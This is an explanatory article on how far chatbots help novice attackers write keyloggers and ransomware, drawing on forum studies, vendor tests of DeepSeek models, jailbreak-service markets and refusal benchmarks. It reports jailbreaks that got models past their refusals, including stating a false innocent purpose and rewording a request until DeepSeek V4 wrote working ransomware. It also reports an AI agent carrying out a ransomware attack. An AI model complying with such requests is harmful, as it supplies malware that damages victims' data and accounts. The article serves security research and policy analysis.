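# Malware written by general-purpose chatbots and what it means for novice attackers

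## What keyloggers and ransomware are, and why a chatbot writing them matters

Malware is software made to harm a computer's user or to act against their will. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, researchers and criminals have got it and rival general-purpose chatbots, which write text and computer code on almost any subject, to produce two of the simpler kinds of malware, keyloggers and ransomware. The companies behind the chatbots train them to refuse such requests, but they sometimes comply anyway. The main worry is that they will help novice attackers, who want to attack computers but cannot write the tools. Hackers call these people "script kiddies" or "skids". Chatbots that write the tools for them might enable many more people to do damage, but this is uncertain because novices could get hold of malware long before chatbots could write it.

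### What the programs do to a victim

A keylogger records what someone types. The US standards agency NIST says in its glossary entry *key logger* that the purpose is to obtain passwords or encryption keys and so get past other security measures. A strong password doesn't help, because the program records it as the owner types it. Victims often install the keylogger themselves after being tricked into downloading it, according to *Keylogger*, a page by the digital-rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation. They see nothing happen and find out later, if at all, perhaps when a stranger logs in to their bank account.

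Ransomware is much harder to miss than a keylogger. It encrypts the victim's files, scrambling them so that only someone with the right key can read them, and the attacker demands payment for the key. *Ransomware 101*, guidance from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, adds that attackers often copy the data first and threaten to sell or leak it. The damage can spread beyond the computers. After an attack on Ireland's health service in May 2021, some surgeons went looking for patients who had already had their operations, according to *Ransomware, extortion and the cyber crime ecosystem* (2023), by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and National Crime Agency. NTIA, a US government telecommunications agency, warns that paying does not guarantee the files' return.

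### Why legitimate software looks the same

A basic keylogger or ransomware program is short because the operating system and standard programming libraries already provide most of the functions it needs. Word processors, video games and screen readers for blind users all read the keyboard, and backup programs routinely encrypt whole folders. The NCSC paper describes writing ransomware as "not technically challenging from a coding perspective". *What is a Keylogger?*, an explainer from the security company Trend Micro, says that one common type of keylogger is hard to distinguish from normal activity because it uses standard system functions.

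Some keyloggers are legitimate products. Parents buy them to supervise children, employers buy them to supervise staff, and researchers use them to study how people type. Critics call some of these products "stalkerware". Some detection programs flag every keylogger on a machine and leave the owner to decide which are legitimate.

Whether such a program is malware depends mostly on who agreed to it, for example on whether the person at the keyboard knew about the recording or whether the owner of the files holds the key. The code may not show this, so a chatbot asked to write it has only the user's word. *Hacking with AI* (Hamin and Scott, 2024), a study for the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, found the same difficulty in much of hacking, because code that serves an attacker closely resembles code written for other purposes. Even a ban on compiling lists of a company's employees, which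 attackers use to pick targets, would hinder journalists and financial analysts.

### How a chatbot comes to refuse

The model behind a chatbot learns from a vast amount of text, including a lot of ordinary code. In learning to write programs that read keyboard input, it also becomes able to write a keylogger. It learns to refuse requests in later training. Developers show the model examples of how to answer, then have it write its own answers, score them, and adjust the model to make the kinds of answers that scored well more likely.

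For years OpenAI scored answers to sensitive requests largely by whether the model had correctly complied or refused. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues at OpenAI describe the weakness of this approach in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025). The model learned to judge the user's apparent intent, then either helped in full or refused. The researchers asked the company's o3 model two questions about pyrotechnics that sought exactly the same information. It answered one in detail and refused the other, which sounded slightly more like a plan to do harm.

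So the stated purpose can determine whether the model helps, and the model can wrongly refuse or wrongly comply. It may refuse a parent or a security student because their legitimate request resembles a harmful one, which is called over-refusal. Someone with worse motives may find a jailbreak, a way of phrasing or framing a request that gets the model to do what its developer trained it to refuse. An obvious example is lying about one's purpose. *OpenSafeIntent* (2026), a set of tests that varies only the apparent intent behind a task, reports that models can reverse their behaviour after a minor paraphrase, and that a model can look safe on average while treating matched versions of one task inconsistently.

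OpenAI's replacement, which it built into GPT-5 in 2025, puts the weight on the answer. During training each answer gets a helpfulness score *h* and a safety score *s*, both between 0 and 1, and the reward is their product:

*r = h × s*

A fully helpful answer that seriously breaks the rules has *s* = 0 and earns no reward. A polite refusal that offers a useful alternative can still earn substantial reward, because indirect help counts towards *h*. The test for wrongdoing became whether an answer would materially lower the barrier to harmful action, though the model still refuses users who state a harmful aim. Yuan and colleagues compared two otherwise matched models on about 9,000 prompts from real ChatGPT traffic. The model with the new training was safer on dual-use requests (those with both legitimate and harmful uses) and about as safe on openly malicious ones.

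A model can explain what a keylogger is and how to find one on a laptop without supplying a working program. This probably helps only partly, because the developer of a parental-control product wants the program itself, and the model then has to guess who is asking.

A safeguard is any measure a developer takes against misuse, including refusal training and closing accounts. Many developers also run a classifier, a separate model that reads requests or answers and flags or blocks forbidden ones. Account bans and these classifiers protect only the service the developer runs, so they don't prevent misuse of an open-weight model, which anyone can download and use without the developer seeing.

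### Three questions to ask of any case

A news story that a chatbot "wrote ransomware" leaves three things to find out:

- Did the model comply?
- Did the code work?
- Did a novice gain anything over what was already available?

Compliance is the easiest to demonstrate and also the easiest to read too much into. Whether a model complies depends heavily on the wording of the request, so one success shows that it can comply but is little evidence of how often it will.

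Whether a chatbot's malware counts as working depends on where it runs and how much human help it needed. A program may work on a researcher's test machine but fail on a computer with up-to-date antivirus software. It may also run only after an expert has repaired it, as with the malware that the security company Tenable got from the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 in March 2025. Coding agents, which are models that write, run and correct code over many steps, can do some of that repair themselves, so findings about how much expert help is needed quickly become outdated.

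Researchers use the term "uplift" for how much more a novice can achieve with AI than with the other means available to them. An expert's demonstration cannot measure this, because the expert could have written the program anyway. Hamin and Scott complained that many early accounts of hacking with ChatGPT came from experts who knew what to ask for. Measuring uplift requires a comparison group, so some researchers have run trials of novices with and without AI. It also requires knowing how else novices could get malware, and there are many ways.

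### Malware was already for sale

Criminals have sold, leaked and rented malware for many years. The NCSC paper reports that one ransomware family's source code was offered for sale for as little as 2,000 US dollars, and that other families' code had leaked to criminal forums or to the public. Keylogging is included in "stealers", programs that also collect saved passwords and card details and cost hundreds to thousands of dollars a month. Some stealers have leaked too.

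Renting is the most common arrangement for ransomware. The operators supply the program, a website for customising it and often a channel for negotiating with victims, and they take a cut of whatever the customer extorts. The NCSC wrote in 2023 that this cut had until recently been about 45%, but that competition was pushing it down. By 2025 one leading operation let its customers keep 80 to 85% of each ransom, according to *IOCTA 2026* (2026), a review of internet crime by Europol, the EU police agency. Europol counted more than 120 active ransomware brands that year and says almost anyone can sign up for the public rental schemes. A would-be extortionist seems to gain little from coaxing a bare-bones version out of a chatbot when the full product is available with no upfront payment.

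The program is also a small part of an attack. Security specialists call the sequence of steps from choosing a target to doing the harm an attack chain. Hamin and Scott condense a standard industry list of fourteen steps into five phases. The table below lists these phases, adds a row for payment, and shows what the NCSC found other criminals selling or using for each one.

| Step | What the attacker has to do | What is already to hand |
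| --- | --- | --- |
| Choosing a target | Learn who is worth attacking and what systems they run | Brokers who sort victims by size and likely value |
| Getting in | Steal a password or exploit a flaw in unpatched software | Stolen passwords, typically under $100; tested access to a company, for thousands |
| Spreading | Move from the first computer to the valuable ones | Tools made for system administrators and security testers |
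| Doing the harm | Encrypt files or copy data out | Ransomware to buy or rent |
| Avoiding detection | Keep antivirus software and staff from noticing | Services that alter malware for this purpose |
| Getting paid | Press the victim, then turn cryptocurrency into cash | Negotiation channels and money launderers |

A chatbot that writes ransomware supplies one of the things an attack needs, which is the program. A keylogger helps to steal passwords, but somebody has to get it onto the victim's machine first. The NCSC adds that relatively few victims pay, and that the small, low-skilled groups who buy finished ransomware code are the least likely to extract large ransoms from big businesses. These groups already have the program and mostly lack the other things an attack needs.

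### What a novice might still gain

A chatbot could make ready-made malware more useful to novices. Someone who cannot code may be unable to adapt leaked malware to a new target or work out why it has stopped running. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026) describes how the early market in hard-to-use criminal tools led to a second market in helping customers set them up, and how sellers later found it more profitable to rent out the tools and help together. Customers probably would not have paid for help they didn't need. A chatbot could provide that help cheaply and at any hour, and the novice would not need to know any criminals. Europol lists AI coding tools, along with leaked code and rental platforms, among the things that let criminals make their own versions of ransomware.

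One weakness in this reply is that a novice who cannot fix a stranger's program may be no better at fixing a chatbot's. In June 2023 Hamin and Scott had four people, three of whom had never written code, try hacking exercises with either ChatGPT or a search engine. ChatGPT sped up the simple tasks, but one participant spent more than an hour following a wrong value it had supplied. We can conclude little about today's systems from four people using a 2023 model, but the same difficulty recurs in larger and later evidence.

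Hughes and colleagues, who work with the Cambridge Cybercrime Centre's archive of underground forums, collected nearly 98,000 discussion threads from November 2022 to December 2025 and read some 3,200 of them closely. Low-skilled users got little from AI coding tools compared with the ready-made scripts they already had. Most of the people who benefited could already program, and they used the tools for routine work. Novices struggled because they didn't know enough to spot and correct the tools' mistakes.

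The researchers then extended the collection to July 2026, when coding agents were in wide use. Many forum members had taken up Anthropic's Claude since January, overwhelmingly for the generic programming that an illegal business needs, but newcomers still complained that they could get nothing useful out of it. Hughes and colleagues concede that the most successful users may have no reason to post on forums, although they would expect at least some of them to boast or to sell the method. Closed ransomware groups, which Europol says develop their own malware and talk in private channels, would hardly appear on the forums at all.

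*Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, also concludes that mid-tier attackers, rather than novices, gain the most from AI, which makes familiar kinds of attack faster and cheaper for them to carry out.

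## ChatGPT on criminal forums, December 2022 to January 2023

By late December 2022, about a month after OpenAI released ChatGPT, members of criminal forums were posting code that they said it had helped them write. Check Point Research, part of the security company Check Point, had already used ChatGPT to build a demonstration attack, from the deceptive email to a program that runs the attacker's commands. It then searched several large hacking forums to see whether criminals were doing anything similar. *OPWNAI* (2023), which it published on 6 January, describes three cases.

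### The three posts

On 29 December someone started a thread about using ChatGPT to recreate malware described in published research, and shared a program that steals files. Check Point analysed the code and confirmed that it was a basic stealer, which searches for 12 common types of file, such as Office documents and PDFs, and sends copies to the attacker. The program didn't protect the stolen files in transit, so other people could have obtained them too. The poster also shared a short program that secretly downloads and runs a common, legitimate application. Check Point noted that someone could easily change it to download malware instead.

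The stealer came closest to being usable malware, but the man who posted it was not a novice. He had previously shared hacking scripts and pirated copies of a piece of Android malware. Check Point thought he wanted to show less capable criminals what ChatGPT could do for them. They would still have had to deliver the program to a victim, and Check Point doesn't report testing it against antivirus software.

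The poster of the encryption script, a user calling himself USDoD, looked more like a beginner. He posted it on 21 December and said it was the first script he had ever created. When another member remarked that it looked like OpenAI's code, USDoD replied that OpenAI had given him a "nice [helping] hand to finish the script". Check Point called the script a hodgepodge of functions for signing, encrypting and decrypting files, all of which had legitimate uses, but wrote that it could become ransomware if someone fixed the faults in the code. We can't tell whether ChatGPT's refusal training failed, because nothing in the exchange Check Point quotes indicates that USDoD told the chatbot of a harmful purpose.

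USDoD was a novice programmer but an experienced criminal. Check Point judged his technical skills to be limited, but he had a good reputation on the forums, where he sold stolen databases and access to companies' networks. According to KrebsOnSecurity (2024), a news site about cybercrime, he became notorious in 2022 for infiltrating the FBI's InfraGard programme and leaking the contact details of 80,000 members. Brazilian police reportedly arrested a 33-year-old man in October 2024 on suspicion of being USDoD. Someone like him already had the access to victims that most would-be extortionists lack, and could have rented finished ransomware.

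The last post, from New Year's Eve, was about using ChatGPT to build a dark-web marketplace, a site where criminals trade stolen accounts, malware or drugs. The published code looks up the current prices of three cryptocurrencies, which many ordinary finance apps also do, and is not malware. It would be a small part of a marketplace's payment system, and Check Point doesn't mention a finished marketplace. In early January, Check Point found more threads about making money with OpenAI's tools, mostly by selling AI-generated art online.

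### How much the posts prove

Check Point could tell what the scripts would do by reading them, but it seems to have had only the posters' statements and screenshots as evidence that ChatGPT helped write them. Forum members want to build a reputation, and in December 2022 posting about ChatGPT was a good way to get noticed. USDoD's admission is perhaps more believable than the other claims, because it reduced his credit for a script he had presented as his own.

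Check Point also had a commercial interest, since it sells protection against malware. Hughes and colleagues, whose study of forum threads is discussed in the previous section, warn that security companies have clear incentives to present small experiments as a major phenomenon. Check Point did not name any victims of the three programs.

Check Point said it was too early to tell whether ChatGPT would become a favourite tool of criminals, and its threat intelligence manager, Sergey Shykevich, called the posters' tools "pretty basic", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *ChatGPT Used to Develop New Malicious Tools*. But Check Point also wrote that some of the cases clearly showed that many criminals using OpenAI's technology had no development skills at all. It describes only one of the three posters, USDoD, as lacking those skills, which is weak evidence for a claim about many criminals.

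Four days later, the security writer Bruce Schneier commented on the findings in *ChatGPT-Written Malware* (Schneier, 2023). He said he didn't know how significant this would become. He wrote that the code "isn't that good, but it's a start", and that the technology would only get better. He thought it mattered because it gave script kiddies new capabilities.

Several of Schneier's readers disagreed. Stéphane Bortzmeyer found the report far-fetched and suspected it was a publicity exercise, because ChatGPT made big mistakes that only an expert would spot. Another reader pointed out that a would-be hacker already had plenty of mature tools, so using ChatGPT seemed like a lot of effort for an uncertain result. Schneier was right that the technology would improve, but evidence from the forums in the first year mostly supports his readers' doubts about novices.

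### From ChatGPT to "uncensored" chatbots

Later in 2023 the security company Sophos examined four criminal forums and found less interest in AI than it had expected. Two of them had fewer than 100 posts about AI, compared with almost 1,000 about cryptocurrencies over a similar period. Sophos' *Cybercriminals can’t agree on GPTs* describes many posts about jailbreaks, which also circulated openly on social media, and many offers of stolen ChatGPT accounts. Members of the two less professional forums shared keyloggers and stealers that they had made with AI. None of these looked novel or sophisticated to Sophos, and hardly anyone admitted to using AI in a real attack.

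Script kiddies were keen to use ChatGPT but often couldn't get past its refusals or, when they did, couldn't understand the errors in its code. One forum administrator had set up a bot for members that ran on ChatGPT, but it also refused to explain how to write malware. When a member asked it for a password-guessing tool, it suggested learning about ethical hacking.

This left an opening for chatbots that never refused. The best known was WormGPT, which its seller announced in March 2023, according to Trend Micro's *Hype vs. Reality*, and was advertising widely by July. According to Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, he claimed to have further trained GPT-J, a small open-weight model, on malware and other criminal material. In August the developers closed the project and blamed press attention. In a farewell message quoted by Sophos, they conceded that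 WormGPT was "nothing more than an unrestricted ChatGPT" and that a well-known jailbreak would work as well or better. Some forum members said the project had been a scam.

### Whether buyers got what they paid for

Lin, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Malla*, identified 14 such services on sale in 2023 and obtained nine. They paid for WormGPT, FraudGPT and BlackHatGPT but never received access. The seller of another service, DarkBERT, became suspicious of their questions and turned them away.

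The researchers identified the model behind seven of the nine services. Six ran on OpenAI models, even though customers were paying to avoid OpenAI's refusals. Three of those six stopped working in January 2024, when OpenAI retired the older models they depended on.

The team then sent the nine services malicious requests taken from the sellers' own advertising. Depending on the service, between 5% and 67% of the answers to requests for malicious code contained a program that would compile, which means only that it was well-formed enough to run. Two security professionals read 30 such programs that antivirus scanners had missed, to see whether they would do harm. Half came from the paid services and half from free equivalents on public chatbot sites. Four did nothing malicious. The others were malicious, and some would delete files or steal data from a browser, for example. So some buyers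 did get simple malware, but paying more didn't reliably get them a better program. BadGPT, at $120 a month, did much worse than Evil-GPT, at $10.

All nine services failed at harder requests. The researchers asked for programs to attack two specific, publicly known flaws in a piece of call-centre software. They got 50 programs, of which 22 compiled and none worked. Eight of the 22 just printed a description of the flaw, and another eight fetched the web page about it. A few of the services' other programs did succeed against training software built to be easy to attack. All the services used models from 2023 or earlier, so these results are weak evidence of what a seller could offer now.

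WormGPT made money whether or not it worked as advertised. Lin and colleagues traced 84 payments to it between July and September 2023, the last of which came a month after the developers had announced its closure. They put the total at $28,325, which looks too high, because the amounts they list, about 0.24 bitcoin and 2.4 ether, were worth less than half of that at the time.

Many of WormGPT's imitators seem to have been wrappers, which pass the customer's request to someone else's model with added instructions. Customers could sometimes tell because, according to Abnormal AI's *What Happened to WormGPT and What Are Cybercriminals Using Now?*, some of the new tools answered that they couldn't perform illegal activities.

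Hughes and colleagues found few satisfied customers in the forum threads collected by the Cambridge researchers. People mostly asked for free access, speculated about the future of hacking, or complained that the services produced no usable code without a lot of expert help. The researchers saw no significant evidence of a beginner making a working tool with one. Discussion of the services declined from early 2024, and members returned to swapping jailbreaks for the mainstream chatbots. By the end of that year, jailbreaks were getting hard to find and usually worked for no more than a week. Some people moved to open-weight models, where a jailbreak keeps working because nobody updates the copy on the user's machine, but these models were slower and generally much less capable. The researchers also found no serious malware for sale that made real use of AI, although Anthropic reported a seller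 of AI-written ransomware in 2025.

### MessiahGPT and the market in 2026

Sellers have kept launching these services, and some still run on mainstream models. In February 2025 one seller offered a tool that turned out to be a wrapper around Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, according to The Record's *Researchers say cybercriminals are using jailbroken AI tools from Mistral and xAI*. In August 2026 researchers at ThreatDown found that Kriminal, a subscription chatbot for criminals, was also reselling jailbroken access to Grok, contrary to its operators' claims, as Todd reported in *Uncensored AI Service Tied to Grok, Despite Its No-Jailbreak Claims*.

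A novice who can't get a jailbreak to work might reasonably pay for a wrapper made by someone who can, and the better the underlying model, the better the code. *Uncensored AI sold on hacking forum* (Markovic, 2026) reports that Sophos found that Luciferus, an uncensored service on sale in September 2026, could generate malware. But a wrapper around a company's service works only until the company notices and cuts it off.

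The seller of MessiahGPT claims to have avoided this dependence. In August 2026, the security company Trellix reported in *Weaponized AI* that he was advertising it as the first model trained with no ethical constraints. He says he trained it from scratch on dark-web archives, leaked documents and unfiltered text from the internet. He promises complete ransomware and stealers, ready to compile, and says it is better than ChatGPT and other mainstream models, which would refuse such requests. Trellix confirmed that the service was running but could not verify the technical claims from outside, and it reports no test of the malware.

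The claim about training is doubtful because building a competitive model from scratch takes a great deal of money, computing power and expertise. Hughes and colleagues think that essentially nobody in the criminal underground could develop a frontier model. Adapting an open-weight model or jailbreaking someone else's, as earlier sellers did, would be much cheaper. Such a product might still write working ransomware, since open-weight models are now far better than GPT-J was, but nobody has published evidence that would settle the question.

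Some sellers make more modest claims. The seller of APEX AI, another service in Trellix's report, calls it "a tool, not a wizard" and says in an advertisement that it can produce small scripts in one go but that serious work takes skill. If that is accurate, APEX AI will be most useful to people who are already skilled.

Trellix concludes that criminals are actively using these services and that more people can now attempt advanced attacks. Its evidence is mainly advertisements, with some customer reviews and replies from interested buyers, and it recommends one of its own products as a defence. *All the Pieces Matter!* (2026), a study of a dark-web fraud forum, only partly supports the idea that AI has made attacks accessible to more people. Members talked about AI mainly when discussing tools and skills. The stages of carrying out a fraud and getting the money out contained only 8 AI-related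 events out of more than 1,000. The study covers fraud rather than malware, but malware forums show the same gap between talking about AI and using it.

Trellix also found a busy trade in stolen accounts for Claude and OpenAI's models. One buyer would take any number of Claude accounts, at prices that depended on the subscription and its remaining allowance. Many criminals apparently still want the mainstream chatbots, even though these refuse some requests and many uncensored ones are available.

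## Tenable's test of DeepSeek R1, March 2025

Tenable's *DeepSeek Deep Dive*, published on 13 March 2025, describes how Nick Miles and other researchers at the security company asked DeepSeek R1 for a Windows keylogger and a simple piece of ransomware. R1 is an open-weight model that the Chinese company DeepSeek had released that January. The researchers noted what they had to fix, so the report shows how much of the malware the chatbot wrote and how much its users had to repair, which forum posts rarely show.

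R1 is a reasoning model, so it writes out intermediate steps before it answers, and the researchers could read those steps. When they first asked for a keylogger, R1 wrote that the user might be trying to learn about cybersecurity but might also have other intentions, and it politely declined. It complied once they stated an innocent purpose, which it could not check.

### What worked and what didn't

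After some back and forth, R1 wrote a keylogger, but Tenable found four errors that stopped it from working. R1 couldn't fix any of them when asked, so the researchers corrected the code by hand. The program then ran and recorded a test phrase typed into another application. It opened no window, but it still appeared in Windows' list of running programs. It also recorded every letter twice, which made the log awkward to read, though someone could probably still have worked out a password from it.

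The researchers then asked R1 to conceal the log. The new version had one critical error, and after they again made the correction themselves, the program encrypted the log and hid it from a casual search. R1 also wrote a separate decryption script, which apparently needed no repairs. It did much worse at hiding the keylogger itself while it was running, and the researchers eventually got that to work only with "lots of manual intervention".

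None of the ransomware samples compiled until the researchers edited them, and only a few then ran. According to SecurityWeek's *DeepSeek’s Malware-Generation Capabilities Put to Test*, the samples together had code to find and encrypt files, launch whenever the computer started, and display a ransom message. Tenable doesn't say how many samples it generated, how long the repairs took, or whether antivirus software would have stopped any of them. It also doesn't report recovering the encrypted files, which an extortionist must be able to do to give victims a reason to pay.

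R1's output described ransomware as a complex task that requires knowledge of cryptography and secure key management. The NCSC considers the coding easy. Both may be right, because encrypting a folder takes little code, but keeping the key from the victim while leaving it usable by the attacker takes more care.

### Code that looks right

A language model learns to write code that resembles its training data, but a program can closely resemble a working one and still not run. One wrong symbol can stop it from compiling. If it compiles, it may still crash, or it may do something other than what the user wanted, possibly with no error message to show what went wrong.

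Older models often wrote code that didn't compile. In 2024, Huang and colleagues used GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI chatbot model, to generate 400 pieces of malware, including keyloggers and ransomware. Only 211 of them compiled, according to *MalGEN* (2025), a later study of AI-generated malware. The share that compiles overstates how often such code is useful, because programs can compile and still not work, as Lin and colleagues found with the call-centre attack programs.

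A transcript or screenshot of code is poor evidence that a chatbot has produced malware. R1's first keylogger probably looked convincing to anyone who couldn't program, and Tenable discovered how far it was from working only when it tried to build and run the code.

### How the headlines put it

Tenable concluded that R1 "can create the basic structure for malware", but that it needed further prompting and, for more advanced features, manual editing. It considered the model useful to beginners mainly for learning. R1 supplied techniques and search terms that could help someone who had never written malicious code learn the main ideas quickly.

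Three press headlines about the test left out the researchers' repairs. SC Media ran *Researchers use jailbreak to build functional malware via DeepSeek*, and CPO Magazine ran *New Tenable Report Finds DeepSeek Can Be Jailbroken to Create Malware*. The headline of Alger (2025), *DeepSeek can develop malware, cyber experts are sharing the risks*, left out the jailbreak as well. All three articles did mention the repairs, and CPO Magazine called the malware rudimentary. The headlines aren't exactly false, but someone who read only the headline would probably assume that the chatbot had delivered a finished program.

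Tenable's own publicity encouraged this. Its announcement, which appears in KBI.Media's *Tenable Research Finds That DeepSeek R1 Can Be Tricked Into Developing Malware*, says DeepSeek "was able to" produce a keylogger and a file-encrypting program once the researchers had got past its refusal. It adds only further down that the output still needed manual refinement.

Itamar Golan, who runs the security company Prompt Security, told SC Media that virtually anyone can now become a hacker and that DeepSeek can generate functional ransomware "with minimal effort", but Bugcrowd founder Casey Ellis called the code "semi-functional" in the same article. CSIS's *Delving into the Dangers of DeepSeek* says DeepSeek lets users generate "fully functional malware from scratch", including ransomware. Tenable's results don't support this claim for R1, because neither the keylogger nor any of the ransomware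 ran until an expert had repaired it.

### Whether a novice could have finished the job

No novices took part in the test, so it can't show how much R1 would help one. The researchers knew what a working keylogger looks like and could find and correct the errors in R1's code. They tried one model, did not count their attempts, and had no comparison group using a search engine or a textbook. US government evaluators have since measured how often DeepSeek's models comply with malicious requests, but in Tenable's test, getting R1 to comply was easier than getting working code from it.

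Tenable sells security products, so it benefits when people worry about malware. But it published R1's failures in detail, which makes its account more believable than most vendors' demonstrations. Its claim that R1 could teach a beginner is plausible but untested.

A novice who had only R1 to rely on would probably have got stuck in March 2025. Four errors are not many for a programmer, but someone who can't read the code needs help correcting them, and R1 had already failed to correct any. The program wouldn't work until all four were fixed. Novices on the forums that Hughes and colleagues studied had the same trouble with AI coding tools. A novice could have asked R1 for a completely new version, but nobody knows how often it would have produced one that worked.

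In a more worrying experiment from the same month, Vitaly Simonovich of the security company Cato Networks, who had never written malware, got R1 and three other chatbots to write programs that steal passwords from the Chrome browser, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researcher Proves GenAI Tools Can Develop Google Chrome Infostealers*. So experience in writing malware wasn't necessary, even in early 2025. But Simonovich is a professional threat researcher, and he may still be a competent programmer or know how to tell whether a program works.

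Even a novice who finished the malware would have gained little. Tenable's keylogger was cruder than those sold to parents and employers, and its ransomware lacked the payment website and negotiation channel that come with rented ransomware. As Tenable suggests, the novice might have learned something from the attempt, but the same concepts can be learned from tutorials and online searches.

R1's open weights were of limited use to beginners because the full model is far too large for an ordinary home computer. Most novices would have used it through DeepSeek's website or another company's service, where the provider could in principle monitor their requests. A criminal group with its own servers could avoid this monitoring, but such a group is also more likely to include a programmer.

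### Better code from newer models

Tenable's most outdated finding is that R1 could not repair its own code. An early sign of this came from *The Future of Malware is LLM-powered* (2025) by Netskope, another security company, which counted successes, unlike Tenable. The test had OpenAI's models write one small component of malware, a script that reports whether it is running on a virtual machine (a computer simulated in software). GPT-4's script was right in 10 of 20 tries on one kind of virtual machine, but in only 3 of 20 on a desktop hosted in the cloud. It was right in 18 of 20 tries on a physical computer, but this means little because a script that always answered "no" would have scored 20.

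In preliminary tests on the cloud desktop, GPT-5 succeeded 18 times out of 20. Its safeguards were also much harder to get around. When Netskope asked for another, more openly malicious program, GPT-5 wrote a safer version that didn't do what the researchers wanted. The main obstacle with OpenAI's models was now refusal training rather than code quality. That is less reassuring for models that write good code but have weaker safeguards.

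In a chat, R1 could not run the code it wrote, so the researchers had to run it and report the errors. Coding agents now run and test their own code, so the user doesn't need to understand the errors. A basic keylogger is a small task for a current agent, which would probably fix errors like R1's quickly.

Agents can cope with failures in real attacks as well. In July 2026 security researchers described a complete ransomware attack that an AI agent had carried out with minimal human intervention, adapting when something failed (Pal, 2026, *AI agent reportedly carried out an entire ransomware attack on its own*). However, Cawley (2026), in *Experts warn of the 'first documented case of agentic ransomware'*, reports that the agent lost the data it had encrypted, so paying would presumably not have helped the victim. An agent can easily check whether its program runs, but it may not notice that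 the program fails at something its user needs, and a novice may not notice either.

### The "accidental" ransomware of July 2026

The same month, TechRadar's headline *DeepSeek accidentally built a working ransomware strain, experts note* suggested that DeepSeek's models could produce ransomware without being asked for it. The article explained that the model had arrived at the technique by accident while responding to an unrealistic, broad prompt. In the researchers' own account, *Browser-Only Ransomware*, Bukhteyev (2026) describes how Check Point Research examined nearly 3,000 files attributed to DeepSeek and classed 1,383 of them as malicious or dangerous. One contained the beginnings of an unusual kind of ransomware, but it was incomplete and couldn't encrypt files reliably. Most of its other features could not have worked as advertised. Check Point's *When AI Invents the Attack*, a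 shorter version for general readers, says that the model "got almost everything wrong".

"Accidentally" is misleading too. Check Point doesn't have the original prompt, but Bukhteyev thinks the user probably asked for a single tool that would steal as much data as possible, encrypt the victim's files and demand a ransom. If so, the user wanted ransomware and got a broken version of it. The user probably didn't expect the model's method, which could really work and which most novices would not have known about. The method was not entirely new, since browser engineers already knew of the risk and academics had published a study of it in 2023.

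The working version came from Check Point's own experiments with DeepSeek V4, then DeepSeek's latest model. V4 consistently refused when the researchers asked for ransomware directly. When they reworded the request in one of the chatbot's modes, V4 still refused several times, but one attempt produced a program that didn't work and another produced a fully working one. In another mode V4 complied consistently, though Bukhteyev doesn't say how much of that code worked. One of its answers described the result as "a crafted trap", which suggests that the model had identified the program's purpose and wrote it anyway. ChatGPT and Claude refused similar requests or wrote harmless versions.

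One success in a handful of attempts is a clear advance on R1, because Bukhteyev mentions no repairs to the program that worked. It also weakens the argument that novices will get stuck on errors. A novice who can't repair a broken program can ask for another one, and only has to be able to tell when a program works. Bukhteyev argues that this kind of trial and error now costs almost nothing.

Check Point says the technique requires no technical expertise, but, like Tenable, it didn't test that claim with novices. Its researchers already knew from the broken sample which idea to pursue. An attacker would still have to trick victims into cooperating.

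Bukhteyev found no evidence that criminals had adopted the technique. But a Check Point colleague, Pedro Drimel Neto, told TechRadar that the company had seen "actual threat actors attempting this attack". Neto may have meant the person behind the broken sample, which would make the two statements compatible. Even so, the quotation makes the threat sound more advanced than the report does.

### From samples to victims

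The 1,383 files are also a poor guide to how many people AI-written malware has harmed, since anyone can generate a malicious file and never use it. Unit 42's *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (2026) covered 405 malware samples with some connection to AI. Only 12 turned up on the computers of customers of Unit 42's parent company, Palo Alto Networks. The rest were mostly researchers' demonstrations, files that companies used to test their defences, and ordinary malware that used the name of an AI product. Seven of the 12 were versions of FunkSec, ransomware that several research teams believe its developers wrote partly with AI. The developers built all seven within six days in January 2025, which suggests that AI was speeding up their work.

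Unit 42 says the company's products blocked every attempt to deliver a sample to a customer, without needing new methods. These figures are older than the report's title implies, because the data from customers' computers end in June 2025, before most of the improvements in coding agents. They also cover only computers that run a commercial security product. A novice's malware would have a better chance on an unprotected home computer, where Unit 42 would not see it.

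Tenable predicted that DeepSeek would fuel further development of AI-generated malware by cybercriminals. Some of the strongest evidence of malicious use since then concerns government-backed hackers. Chinese state-affiliated groups more than doubled their attacks after they began using AI for mundane tasks and to develop advanced malware, according to Deccan Chronicle's *China’s Hackers Use DeepSeek for Attacks, Researchers Say* (2026). Such groups have people who can get faulty AI-written code to work, as Tenable's researchers did with R1's keylogger.

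## How often models refuse to write malware

Tenable's researchers got DeepSeek R1 to write malware, but they didn't measure how often it refused. In a refusal benchmark, researchers send a set of malicious requests to several models and label each answer as a refusal or something else. Testing many models produces thousands of answers, so another AI model, called the judge, usually labels them. The refusal rate is the share of answers labelled as refusals.

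*Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents* (Young and Moody, 2026) reviews thirteen sets of requests published between July 2023 and October 2025. The sets range in size from 100 to 12,662 requests. Young and Moody conclude that refusal rates from different sets can't be compared, because the sets measure different things.

Only 129 of the 520 requests in AdvBench, the oldest set, ask for a program. Another set, CIRCLE, asks chatbots that can run code to run programs that use up the computer's memory, processor time or disk space. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 refused 0.5% of those requests. The requests in a third set, Scam2Prompt, look like ordinary programming jobs and state no harmful purpose. Scam2Prompt measures how often the resulting code contains a scam web address. Refusing its requests would mostly turn away honest programmers, so a high refusal rate would be a fault.

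### Whether the labels are right

Some answers are hard to label. A model might decline to write ransomware but supply a harmless program that encrypts a single file, and two careful people could disagree about whether it had refused. A common measure of such disagreement is Fleiss' kappa, which compares how often several judges agree with how often they would agree by chance:

*κ = (P − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)*

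Here *P* is the share of pairs of labels that match, and *Pₑ* is the share that would match if the judges handed out the same labels at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. If the judges' labels match 90% of the time and half of all the labels are refusals, they would match 50% of the time by chance, so kappa is 0.8.

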